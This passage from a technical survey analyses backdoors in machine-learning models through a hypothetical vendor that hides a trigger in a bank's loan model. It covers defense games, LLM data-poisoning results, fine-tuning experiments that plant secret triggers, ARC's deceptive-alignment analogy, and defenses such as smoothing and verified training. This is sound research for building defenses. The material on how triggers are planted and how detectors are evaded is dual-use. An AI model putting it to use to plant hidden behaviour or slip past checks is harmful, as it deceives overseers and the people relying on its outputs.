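So far, Snoogle has written the weights and chosen which applications to trigger. Theorists have also studied planters who can't do one of these things. In one setting, the triggered input is drawn at random, and the defender can examine it when it arrives. In the other, the planter can only supply labels for training data.

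### A game with a random trigger

The undetectability theorems apply to a bank that inspects a model before any suspicious application arrives. A bank that waits until run time can examine the application as well as the model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game for this situation. The game uses a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all neural networks with a particular architecture.

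1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
2. A random draw from $D$ gives the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$. It is valid if $f^*(x^*)\ne f(x^*)$ and $\Pr_{x\sim D}[f^*(x)\ne f(x)]\le\varepsilon$.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The defender sees the function's full description and can draw more inputs from $D$.
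5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting wins if the function was $f$, and rejecting wins if it was $f^*$. The defender also wins on receiving an $f^*$ that is not valid.

The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every planter, where guessing wins half the time. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of ordinary inputs on which the planter may change the model, so it limits the trigger mass.

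An attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original. Christiano and colleagues show with a small example that even a random trigger does not help the defender if the attacker sees it before choosing $f$. Let $\mathcal{F}$ contain, for each $n$-bit string $a$, the indicator function $\mathbb{1}_a$, which outputs 1 on $a$ and 0 elsewhere, and let $D$ be uniform.

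An attacker who saw $x^*$ first would choose $f=\mathbb{1}_{x^*}$ and $f^*=\mathbb{1}_b$ for a random $b$, in effect removing a backdoor that was already in $f$. These functions disagree only on $x^*$ and $b$. The defender receives either $\mathbb{1}_{x^*}$ with a fresh random input or $\mathbb{1}_b$ with $x^*$. Either way, this is a random function from the class with an unrelated random input, so no method can do better than guessing.

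In the actual game, the attacker has to commit to some $f=\mathbb{1}_a$ before the trigger $x^*$ is drawn. The trigger then almost certainly differs from $a$, and the only function in the class that disagrees with $f$ at $x^*$ is $\mathbb{1}_{x^*}$. The defender can run the function on the input and reject if the output is 1. Under the uniform distribution, this defense fails with probability $2^{-n}$.

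### How much disagreement the defender can tolerate

How small $\varepsilon$ must be depends on how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces those labels. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, $d$, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The indicator functions have VC dimension 1, because a single input can receive either label but none of them outputs 1 on more than one input.

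Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the largest possible VC dimension of ReLU networks with $W$ weights and $L$ layers grows as $WL\log W$ at practical depths. Ignoring constants, that is about $2\times10^8$ for a million weights and ten layers.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can achieve a confidence that satisfies

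$$\max\!\big(\tfrac12,\,1-15d\varepsilon\big)\ \le\ \text{best confidence}\ \le\ \max\!\big(\tfrac12,\,1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon\big).$$

As the security parameter grows, the confidence therefore tends to 1 exactly when $d\varepsilon$ tends to 0. If $d=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, the best confidence is between 98.5% and 99.95%. With the same $d$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-3}$, the best confidence is at most 50.05%, which is barely better than guessing.

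To achieve the lower bound, the defender relearns the function from ordinary inputs and takes a vote. The method relies on a classical result of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, who showed how to predict a function's value on a random input from $m-1$ labelled examples with an error rate of at most $d/m$:

1. Draw $m-1$ ordinary inputs, label them with the received function, and predict the label of the received input.
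2. Repeat this $r$ times with fresh inputs.
3. Reject if most of the predictions differ from the function's actual output.

If the defender received $f$, each prediction is wrong with probability at most $d/m$, so by Markov's inequality the probability that most of them are wrong is at most $2d/m$.

If the defender received $f^*$, a prediction can fail because the sample contains an input on which $f^*$ and $f$ disagree. Setting $m$ to about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ keeps the chance of this below one fifth per sample, and the chance that a quarter of the votes fail this way is at most $e^{-r/200}$. A prediction can also fail when all the labels are right, and the chance that a quarter of the votes fail this way is at most $4d/m$. Averaging over the coin toss gives a failure probability of about $3d/m$ for large $r$, which is below $15d\varepsilon$.

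The proof relies on a random trigger because the error rate $d/m$ is an average over inputs from $D$. The trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random from $D$ after the attacker has fixed $f$, so the average applies to $x^*$. An attacker who chose $x^*$ could pick an input that the prediction method gets wrong.

For the upper bound, the attacker takes $d$ inputs that the class shatters, gives $d-1$ of them probability $\varepsilon$ each, and labels those at random. To plant the backdoor, the attacker flips the label of $x^*$. A random labelling with one label flipped is still random, so when one of these $d-1$ inputs arrives, the defender can only guess whether its label was flipped.

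Cryptographic triggers are far rarer than this defence requires. With $\varepsilon=2^{-128}$ and $d=2\times10^8$, the failure bound is about $10^{-29}$. The defender would not need to vote. A sample of $100d$ inputs would almost certainly contain no disagreement, and a single prediction would be wrong at most 1% of the time. But a trigger that fires on one application in a million gives $d\varepsilon=200$, and the theorem guarantees nothing better than guessing.

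The voting idea comes from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022), which considers attackers such as a loan applicant who alters a bank's training records to get approved. If the attacker can replace a share $\eta$ of the records, the best achievable error is of order $d\eta$, provided some rule in the class fits the honest records perfectly. Real repayment records rarely meet this condition, because two identical applicants may behave differently.

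*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) reports that without that assumption, the best achievable excess error rises to about $\sqrt{d\eta}$, and only randomized training methods achieve it. With $d=100$ and $\eta=10^{-6}$, this excess error rises from about 0.01% to about 1%, ignoring constants. The run-time game avoids this loss because the defender takes the labels from the received function, which always gives the same answer to the same input.

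### Defenders with limited time

The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method works whenever $\varepsilon$ is below one over some polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$.

Efficient learnability is enough for this. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples to find, with high probability, a rule that is right on nearly all inputs. The defender can replace the slow prediction method with such an algorithm and vote as before.

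But efficient learnability is not necessary for defense. One example is a class of $2^n$ random functions, which no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid $f^*$ to choose and the defender can accept everything. In a less trivial version, each function's description also records one exceptional input, which has its own output. The attacker can now plant a backdoor, but the defender only has to check whether the input is the exceptional one. The proof assumes a random oracle, a public random function that every program can consult. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that one-way functions would be enough.

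For Boolean circuits of polynomial size, efficient defence is impossible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker uses a puncturable pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random. Its key has a "punctured" version that computes every output except the one at a chosen input, which still looks like a coin toss to anyone who has only the punctured key. The proof moves from $f$ to $f^*$ in three steps:

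1. The original $f$ is an obfuscated circuit that contains the full key.
2. Replace it with an obfuscated circuit that contains the key punctured at $x^*$ and the correct output bit for $x^*$. The two circuits behave identically, so obfuscation hides the change.
3. Flip the stored bit to get $f^*$. No efficient procedure can notice, because the correct bit already looked like a coin toss.

This backdoor changes the output on only one input. An efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing, but a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. If circuits have descriptions of a million bits, the class contains at most $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ functions, so its VC dimension is at most a million. With $\varepsilon=2^{-128}$, voting would fail with probability below $10^{-31}$. Christiano and colleagues add that the trigger would be easy to detect with the full key, which suggests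 a defender could benefit from knowing how the planter built the model.

Small decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose the trees have at most $s$ leaves, inputs are uniformly random and $\varepsilon<\delta^2/s^2$. The defender follows the input to its leaf and rejects it if $2^{-k}\le\delta/s$, where $k$ is the number of different bits checked on the way. With 1,000 leaves and $\delta=0.01$, the defender rejects any input whose path checks 17 or more different bits.

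The method works because a leaf at depth $k$ receives a share $2^{-k}$ of all inputs. In an honest tree, the leaves with shares of at most $\delta/s$ have a total share of at most $\delta$, so a random input rarely reaches one. The same holds for $x^*$ in the original tree $f$. The two trees disagree on every input that shares a leaf with $x^*$ in both trees, and the share of such inputs is at least the product of the two leaves' shares. This product can be at most $\varepsilon$, so if the leaf in $f$ is shallow, the leaf in $f^*$ must be deep.

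The defender evaluates the tree once, which is much faster than learning it. But the proof assumes uniform inputs, and a bank's applications are far from uniform because income, age and loan size are related. The idea may also be difficult to extend to other models. Christiano and colleagues give two logical formulas that disagree on only one input. On random inputs, every gate of the backdoored formula receives each combination of values at least one-eighth of the time, so no single gate receives an unusual combination on the input that triggers the backdoor.

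### Triggers that are not random

Snoogle signs the applications it wants approved, so they are not random draws from the ordinary distribution. The defender's guarantee is also an average over that distribution, so it does not cover the signed applications. Relearning might still work in practice, because a model trained on ordinary applications with Snoogle's labels would have no examples from which to learn the signature check. But no theorem bounds the relearned model's error on the signed applications.

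*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game in which the attacker does choose the inputs. The defender trains the model and may flag a suspicious batch. For tasks of bounded VC dimension, some defence works against every attacker, even one with unlimited time. But under cryptographic assumptions, for some harder tasks an attacker can produce ordinary-looking inputs that fool even defenders with more resources than the attacker. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker chooses the distribution but not the trigger. Głuch and colleagues consider the two games incomparable, because their own attacker chooses the inputs but not the distribution.

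The random trigger also makes the run-time game a weaker model of the problem that motivated it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues developed the game, wanted to model an AI system that behaves well in training but badly once it finds clues that training is over. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* concedes that such clues would depend on the system's own reasoning rather than on chance, and that training a replacement could reproduce the problem. It proposes variants in which the attacker has more control over the trigger, or in which the defender can see the attacker's computation.

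### Planting through labels alone

Suppose instead that the bank trains its own model but buys some of the training records from Snoogle. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, show that a planter can install a backdoor through training data alone. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents in which gibberish followed a fixed trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, even though the documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents.

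Kaneko investigated whether a planter could use the same route to install a rule that nobody else can work out, rather than a simple trigger such as a fixed phrase. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is triggered and 0 otherwise. In his definition of poisoning, the training procedure $\mathsf{Train}$ gets information about $V$ only from a sample $S$ of labelled examples $(x_i,V(x_i))$ whose inputs come from a distribution $D$. The network's design, its starting weights and the random choices in training must not depend on $V$. The planter may choose $D$ so that triggered inputs are common, and may even run the training. The defender knows the training procedure and can read the finished weights.

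Let $B(M,x)$ be 1 if the planted behaviour fires when model $M$ receives $x$. Suppose the backdoor fails to fire on a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and fires by mistake on a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of the others. Kaneko's central lemma makes precise the idea that installing the rule is itself a way of learning it. Define

$$h_S(x)=B(\mathsf{Train}(S),x).$$

This procedure takes labelled examples and returns a rule that says which inputs are triggered. It is efficient if training is efficient, and it uses no information about $V$ beyond the labels, so it is a learning algorithm in the ordinary sense. Its mistakes are exactly those of the backdoor, so

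$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[h_S(x)\ne V(x)]\ \le\ \varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0]\ \le\ \max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1).$$

If poisoning can install a trigger rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the planter used can recover the rule by running the same training. So no efficient poisoning procedure can install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. A secret key does not help the planter, because the defender would see a key in the input, and a key in the weights could only have got there through the labels.

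As with the signature backdoor, someone who can recognise triggered applications may still be unable to write them. The lemma therefore rules out a secret trigger rule, but not a trigger that only the key holder can use.

### Experiments on language models

Kaneko tested the dichotomy on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The backdoor was supposed to fire if a secretly weighted sum of the numbers, modulo 1,024, was at least 512. In the easy version, the sum was just the number at one secret position. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The attacker fine-tuned a model to print a fixed sentence on triggered inputs, and the defender fine-tuned another copy to say whether an input was triggered. Both used the same number of examples.

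The table gives the results with 10,000 triggered examples. Accuracy is the average of the success rates on triggered and other inputs, so 0.50 is chance.

| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker on training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
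| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

With the hard rule, the models memorised many of their training examples but did no better than chance on new inputs. With the easy rule, attacker and defender improved together, from about chance with ten triggered examples to between 0.67 and 0.83 with a thousand. The easy rule was just as secret as the hard one, so secrecy alone did not protect it. The models' failure to learn the hard rule is evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, but a specialised algorithm might learn it, because sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic hardness.

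In a second experiment, the backdoor fired only if an input contained all of $k$ chosen strings, with $k$ from 1 to 10. Kaneko recorded the smallest sample, on a grid from 30 to 10,000 examples, that brought each party's error down to 5%. The median sample sizes for the attacker and defender were equal or one grid step apart at every $k$. He also adapted three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's and defender's accuracies were 0.86 and 0.84 for sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 for writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 for the word pattern.

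### Where the defender's examples come from

These results assume that the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not provide such examples, and that his theorem covers only what a defender can learn from the examples. He tested one way to obtain them, using a search tool to propose likely triggers and then running the backdoored model to label them. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight, the defender needed about one grid step more data, and with ten, most runs failed.

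Labelling was easy because the models printed a fixed sentence when the backdoor was triggered. A backdoored loan classifier just approves the application, so the bank cannot tell whether the backdoor caused the approval without knowing what a clean model would have decided.

A defender might instead read the trigger from the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a statistic that ranked the exact trigger token first in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors without running the model. But an attacker who included the statistic in the training objective defeated it with no trade-off. Kaneko's lemma also doesn't cover this attacker, because information about the trigger now enters through the objective as well as the labels. A defender who cannot get examples may have to repair the model without finding the trigger, as in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024).

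The examples must also come from the same distribution $D$ that the planter used. In Kaneko's number experiment, half of the inputs were triggered. Practically none of a bank's ordinary applications would be, so the rule "nothing is ever triggered" would have a tiny overall error but miss every application that Snoogle signed. The planter can also make the distributions differ on purpose. *Lilith* (2026) studies planters who train with one trigger and attack with others.

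### Planters outside both results

According to Kaneko, no known cryptographic backdoor is planted through labels. Kalavasis and colleagues choose the function directly and obfuscate it, while Bogdanov and colleagues tamper with the random first layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes another backdoor, which the planter hides in the weights under a hardness assumption. The table shows which planters the two results cover.

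| What the planter does | Random-trigger theorem | Labels-only lemma |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the backdoored function after a random draw of the trigger | Covered, if $\varepsilon$ is small and the defender has unlimited time | Not covered |
| Supplies labels that teach a chosen trigger phrase | Not covered | Covered, if the defender has examples from the same distribution |
| Tailors the training inputs to a secret key | Not covered | Not covered |
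| Tampers with the randomness of training | Not covered | Not covered |
| Writes a signature check into the weights and signs chosen inputs | Not covered | Not covered |

Snoogle is in the last row. The bank could move Snoogle to the second row by training the model itself, with its own code and random numbers, and buying only labels for applications the bank had collected. Snoogle might still be able to install a simple trigger with a few hundred false labels. But it could no longer install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn, and the bank could recover any rule Snoogle did install once the bank had enough labelled examples of the trigger.

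## Which guarantees cover a key holder too?

A guarantee protects the bank from Snoogle's customers only if it holds for every application, including those written by somebody with the trigger key. The bank can't get such a guarantee by inspecting the model, because deciding whether a trigger exists is intractable in general. But it can get one by changing its use of the model or by taking control of how Snoogle makes the model. Randomised smoothing, random self-reduction and verified training work this way, and their proofs hold regardless of who knows the key.

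### Averaging over noise

In randomised smoothing, the bank scores many slightly altered copies of an application and uses the average. Let $M$ be Snoogle's model, with scores from $-1$ (refuse) to $1$ (approve), and let an application consist of $d$ numbers. The smoothed model is

$$\bar M(x)=\mathbb{E}_t\,[M(x+t)],$$

where $t$ adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number. Goldwasser and colleagues state that for every such $M$, every $\sigma>0$ and every two applications $x$ and $x'$,

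$$|\bar M(x)-\bar M(x')|\ \le\ \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\| .$$

Snoogle may have designed $M$ to defeat this very defence, and a key holder may have chosen both applications. The bound still holds because, when $x$ and $x'$ are close compared with $\sigma$, the noise spreads them over nearly the same cloud of inputs. The two scores are then averages of one function over nearly the same points. If $\varphi$ is the density of the noise,

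$$|\bar M(x)-\bar M(x')|\ \le\ \int |M(s)|\,\big|\varphi(s-x)-\varphi(s-x')\big|\,ds\ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\|x-x'\|}{\sigma}.$$

The last step uses the standard formula for the total variation distance between two Gaussians. It gives a constant of about 0.8, compared with 3.8 in the published theorem. The published proof omits a cross term when expanding a square, but its conclusion is correct.

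The bank assumes that nobody can predict the noise, rather than that nobody knows the key. It has to draw fresh noise after the application arrives, like the salt that repairs a backdoored random number generator. If it reused a fixed set of noise vectors, a key holder who knew them could tailor an application to them. This also takes more computation. With 5,000 noisy copies, the bank can estimate the average to within 0.05 with a probability above 99%.

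The larger drawback of smoothing is lost accuracy. Suppose that moving an input by a distance $r$ changes the true score $f^*$ by at most $Lr$, and that ordinary inputs are uniform over some region of finite volume. Goldwasser and colleagues show that smoothing then raises the average error by at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$. The factor $\sqrt d$ appears because noise in $d$ coordinates moves an input by about $\sigma\sqrt d$ in total, although the protection extends only to distances of order $\sigma$.

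How much this matters depends on which inputs carry the trigger. Suppose an application contains 200 amounts and a signature trigger changes 129 of them by a dollar each. The total distance is $\sqrt{129}\approx11.4$, and noise with a standard deviation of \$37 keeps the change in score below 0.25. If the true score changes by at most 0.00001 per dollar, the average error rises by only about 0.01. But if the trigger flips 129 yes-or-no answers, coded as $1$ and $-1$, the distance is 22.7 and the same protection requires a standard deviation of about 73, which is large enough to obscure the answers.

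Goldwasser and colleagues give an asymptotic example in which a key holder would have to flip on the order of $\sqrt d$ entries to change the score much. But the constants are unfavourable. If the original error is 0.05, their choice of $\sigma$ guarantees protection against a single flip only when $d$ reaches about 270 million, even with the smaller constant.

The bound on changes in score needs no assumption about the data, so the bank can smooth the model first and then measure the smoothed model's accuracy on held-back records instead of trusting the smoothness assumption.

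### Where smoothing fails

A planter who expects noise of size $\sigma$ can use a trigger that changes the input by much more than $\sigma$. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an error-correcting code would let the signature survive the noise. The bank therefore needs an upper bound on how far a triggered application can differ from the original without a clerk noticing, and has to choose $\sigma$ well above that bound.

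A trigger also need not move anything. Alam and Saalmann describe a version of smoothing for yes-or-no decisions, due to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, which takes the most common decision among the noisy copies. If a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies agree, the decision is the same everywhere within a distance

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of the application, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. With $\sigma=37$, agreement of 99% gives a radius of about 86, and agreement of 51% gives less than 1.

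This radius shows that similar applications get the same decision, but that decision may be wrong. Snoogle could make the model approve everything in a large ball around one favoured customer's application. Nearly all the noisy copies would fall in the ball, so the bank would get a large radius even if the loan was bad. In high dimensions, such a ball contains a tiny share of ordinary applications, so the accuracy test would miss it too.

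Smoothing doesn't help against the 2026 backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues either, because it only limits how different the outputs of similar inputs can be. The backdoor lets the key holder make two very different inputs produce almost the same output.

### Recovering an answer from random queries

To correct the decision on the favoured customer, the bank needs information from applications far from that customer's. It can get this if the true function is randomly self-reducible, meaning that its value at any input can be computed from its values at random inputs, each of which, taken alone, has the ordinary distribution. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1980s to correct programs that give wrong answers on some inputs.

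Linear functions are the simplest case. Let inputs be lists of whole numbers modulo a prime $q$, let $f(x)=a_1x_1+\dots+a_nx_n$ modulo $q$, and suppose that $M$ disagrees with $f$ on a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. To evaluate $f$ at $x$, the bank draws a uniformly random $r$ and computes

$$M(x+r)-M(r).$$

If both answers are right, the result is $f(x+r)-f(r)=f(x)$. For example, suppose $q=101$, $f(x)=3x_1+5x_2$, and Snoogle has made the model answer 90 at $x=(10,20)$, where the right answer is 29. With $r=(47,88)$, the bank asks about $x+r=(57,7)$ and $r$ instead. The model answers 4 and 76, and $4-76=-72$, which is 29 modulo 101.

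The failure bound takes one line. The vector $r$ is uniform, and so is $x+r$, because adding a fixed $x$ only shuffles the possible values. Each query therefore hits one of the model's errors with probability $\varepsilon$, and

$$\Pr_r\big[M(x+r)-M(r)\ne f(x)\big]\ \le\ \Pr_r[M(x+r)\ne f(x+r)]+\Pr_r[M(r)\ne f(r)]\ =\ 2\varepsilon .$$

The union bound applies even though the two queries are not independent. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, one attempt fails at most 2% of the time. If the bank makes 15 attempts with fresh $r$ and takes the most common answer, the chance of a wrong result is below $2\times10^{-10}$.

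This bound holds for every $M$ with error rate $\varepsilon$ and for every $x$, even if someone with the key and unlimited time chose $x$ after studying the model. The probability is only over $r$, which the bank draws after $M$ and $x$ are fixed. With the random checksum, Snoogle has the advantage of drawing last, and outsiders fail because they fixed their inputs before it drew its key.

Polynomials have a similar property. Alam and Saalmann explain the classical method for finding the value at $x$ of a polynomial of total degree $k$ over a finite field. The bank draws a random direction $b$ and queries the model at $x+b, x+2b, \ldots, x+(k+1)b$. Along this line the polynomial depends on a single variable, so $k+1$ correct values determine it and give its value at $x$. Each point is uniform on its own, so if the model's error rate is at most $1/(3(k+1))$, all the queried values are correct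 with probability at least $2/3$.

### What a mitigator guarantees

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Shafi Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan turn this method into a general defence. A mitigator is an efficient procedure that can query a suspect model and draw clean labelled records. A local mitigator returns a label for a single input $x^*$, while a global mitigator returns a new model.

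For numerical labels, a local mitigator $\mathsf{Mit}$ is secure for a family of data distributions if, for every distribution $D$ in the family, there is a function $g_D$ such that for every model $M$ with

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[|M(x)-y|\ge\delta_0\big]\le\varepsilon$$

and every input $x^*$,

$$\Pr\big[\,|\mathsf{Mit}^{M}(x^*)-g_D(x^*)|\ge\delta_1\,\big]\le \mathrm{negl}(s).$$

The parameter $s$ controls how many queries the mitigator makes, and the mitigator's answers must also be accurate on average. The definition fixes $g_D$ before $M$, so the planter, Snoogle, can't influence $g_D$. The function may still be wrong at $x^*$, as any honest model may be, but Snoogle can't have chosen the mistake.

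For a global mitigator, the corresponding condition fixes a distribution of clean models in advance. For any accurate input model, the distribution of the output model must be within negligible total variation distance of the fixed one. This comparison covers the whole function, including every triggered input, and places no limit on the planter's computing power.

A bank could satisfy both definitions by throwing Snoogle's model away and training its own, so a useful mitigator must need far fewer resources than that. It also needs the suspect model to be accurate, which the bank can check with on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ records. The security assumption is that the true data belong to the family and that Snoogle does not determine them. In the run-time game with random triggers, by contrast, the attacker picks the distribution and the input is drawn at random.

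### Linear and polynomial data

With real numbers, the simple trick breaks down. If ordinary inputs are uniform over a ball, $x^*+r$ may fall outside it, and its distribution depends on $x^*$, which the key holder chose. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* solves this by choosing two points on a line through $x^*$:

1. Draw $x$ uniformly from the set of inputs, and let $t$ be the length of the line from $x^*$ through $x$ to the boundary.
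2. Draw a distance $r'$ between 0 and $t$ with density $n r'^{\,n-1}/t^n$, and let $x'$ be the point on the line at that distance from $x^*$.
3. Query the model at $x$ and $x'$, fit a straight line to the two answers, and read off its value at $x^*$.
4. Repeat, discard pairs of points that are too close together, and take the median.

The density in the second step makes $x'$ uniform over the whole set. Choosing a point uniformly along the line would not do this, because nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface in high dimensions. In 100 dimensions, half of a ball's points lie between 98.6% and 99.7% of the way from the centre to the surface. If $x^*$ is the centre, the two queried points are therefore typically about a hundredth of a radius apart, and extending the line back to the centre magnifies any error in the answers about a hundredfold.

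The theorem assumes that the labels are within $\delta/(20n)$ of some linear function (plus a constant) on at least 99% of inputs, and that the model's answers are within $\delta/(20n)$ of the labels on at least 99% of inputs. The mitigator then returns a value within $\delta$ of the linear function at every $x^*$, except with negligible probability. It uses no labelled records, and the number of queries doesn't depend on $n$.

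With $n=100$ and $\delta=0.1$, the required precision is 0.00005. Repayment records aren't that precise, because each outcome is 0 or 1 and the true chance is usually in between. The saving is also modest for a problem of that size, since a bank with a few hundred clean records could fit a linear rule itself.

A planter can still place the answer anywhere within the permitted error of $\delta$. A second theorem removes part of this freedom if the labels are a linear function plus independent random noise that the planter doesn't control. The mitigator then uses clean records to estimate and subtract any constant bias in its answers. The expected answer at every input is exactly right, although the planter can still influence how much the answer varies. Errors grow by a factor of about $n^{0.9}$ instead of $n$, or about 4,000 instead of 10,000 when $n=10{,}000$.

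For polynomials of degree $k$, the mitigator queries $k+1$ points on a line and needs

$$\delta_0=\frac{\delta_1}{4\,(80\,n k^2)^k},\qquad \varepsilon\le\frac1{20k}.$$

With $n=100$ and $k=2$, a final error of 0.1 requires the model to be accurate to within about $2\times10^{-11}$ on 97.5% of inputs, which is far more accurate than any ordinary training procedure achieves.

A better algorithm could improve the constants, but no algorithm can avoid a loss of order $n^{ck}$, for some constant $c$, if the bank wants to recover the true function at exactly the inputs the key holder chooses. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* proves this by comparing the zero function with $(1-\|x\|^2)^{k/2}$ on the unit ball. For $n=100$ and $k=4$, the two functions agree to within 0.01 on more than 99% of the ball, but differ by 1 at the centre. A model that is accurate on ordinary inputs therefore contains almost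 no information about which function is the true one, so a key holder can safely ask about the centre.

### Fourier-heavy functions

The result for global mitigation assumes that inputs are lists of $n$ entries, each $1$ or $-1$, with all lists equally likely. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the entries. A function is $\tau$-heavy if each of its non-zero weights is at least $\tau$ in absolute value.

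Suppose a loan should go to anyone who meets at least two of three conditions. With $1$ for "yes" and $-1$ for "no", the rule is

$$\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3,$$

so $\tau=\tfrac12$. The theorem applies if the model's error rate, and the rate at which true labels depart from the rule, are both at most $(\tau/12)^2=1/576$. Errors this rare can shift any weight by at most $1/6$. The four true weights therefore stay above $1/3$ in size and all the others stay below $1/6$, whatever Snoogle has planted.

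The bank finds the large weights with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which needs only queries to the model and doesn't have to try every parity, of which there are about a trillion for an application with 40 yes-or-no answers. The algorithm returns the same four parities for every sufficiently accurate model. The bank then re-estimates the four weights from its own clean records and discards Snoogle's model. The new model depends on Snoogle's only through the list of parities, which Snoogle couldn't change.

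This class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few entries. For Boolean functions of degree $\log_2 n$, the mitigator runs in polynomial time, while the known method of learning from records alone takes time of order $n^{\log n}$. The error rate must again be very low, at most one in 360,000 when $n=100$.

### Natural data

A mitigator can beat ordinary training only if the data have structure it can exploit. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* shows that if labels are completely random, $q$ queries to the model help no more than about $2q$ extra labelled records would. Queries also give no general advantage if the procedure must work for every distribution of inputs.

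Loan applications surely have structure, but nobody has shown that it is of a useful kind. Adding a random vector to an application could produce a 19-year-old with 60 years of employment. The bank has never tested the model on such applicants, so the model's measured accuracy does not bound its error on them. It is an open question whether broader families that resemble real data allow mitigation. Alam and Saalmann ask whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way.

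*Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes a system that automatically discovers self-reductions, including one for the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that turns a score into a probability. The sigmoid has one because the odds at $x$ equal the odds at $x+r$ divided by the odds at $r$. But correcting one component of a network, such as a sigmoid, doesn't correct the whole network.

For a bank without such structure, training the delivered model a little further on the bank's own records can fail completely to disrupt a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be converted, with one extra layer and a moderate increase in size, into one that computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss function. The conversion adds enough redundancy that slightly changing any single weight doesn't affect the output. Gradient descent therefore leaves the weights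 unchanged, and the backdoor stays.

### Proving that training was honest

The bank could instead stop Snoogle from planting anything. It would specify a training procedure $\mathsf{Train}$, a dataset $S$ and a random string $\rho$, and demand a proof that the delivered weights are what the procedure produces. Cryptographers have proof systems whose proofs are short and quick to check, even when the computation was long. Zero-knowledge versions also keep its details private. The guarantee is that for every efficient trainer $P$,

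$$\Pr\big[(M,\pi)\leftarrow P(S,\rho):\ \text{the bank accepts } \pi \text{ and } M\ne\mathsf{Train}(S;\rho)\big]\le\mathrm{negl}(n).$$

This guarantee is against a bounded class, and that class includes Snoogle, even with all its keys. A key for signing loan applications doesn't help forge a proof about training. The guarantee would fail against someone who knew a secret about the proof system itself. Some proof systems use public parameters generated from a secret that allows forgery, so Snoogle must not generate them.

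The string $\rho$ matters as much as the proof. The random-feature backdoor of 2022 and the 2026 backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues need only tampered random numbers, so Snoogle could truthfully prove that it had followed the procedure, and the bank would accept a backdoored model. Examining the numbers afterwards would not reliably expose either backdoor, so the bank has to control where they come from.

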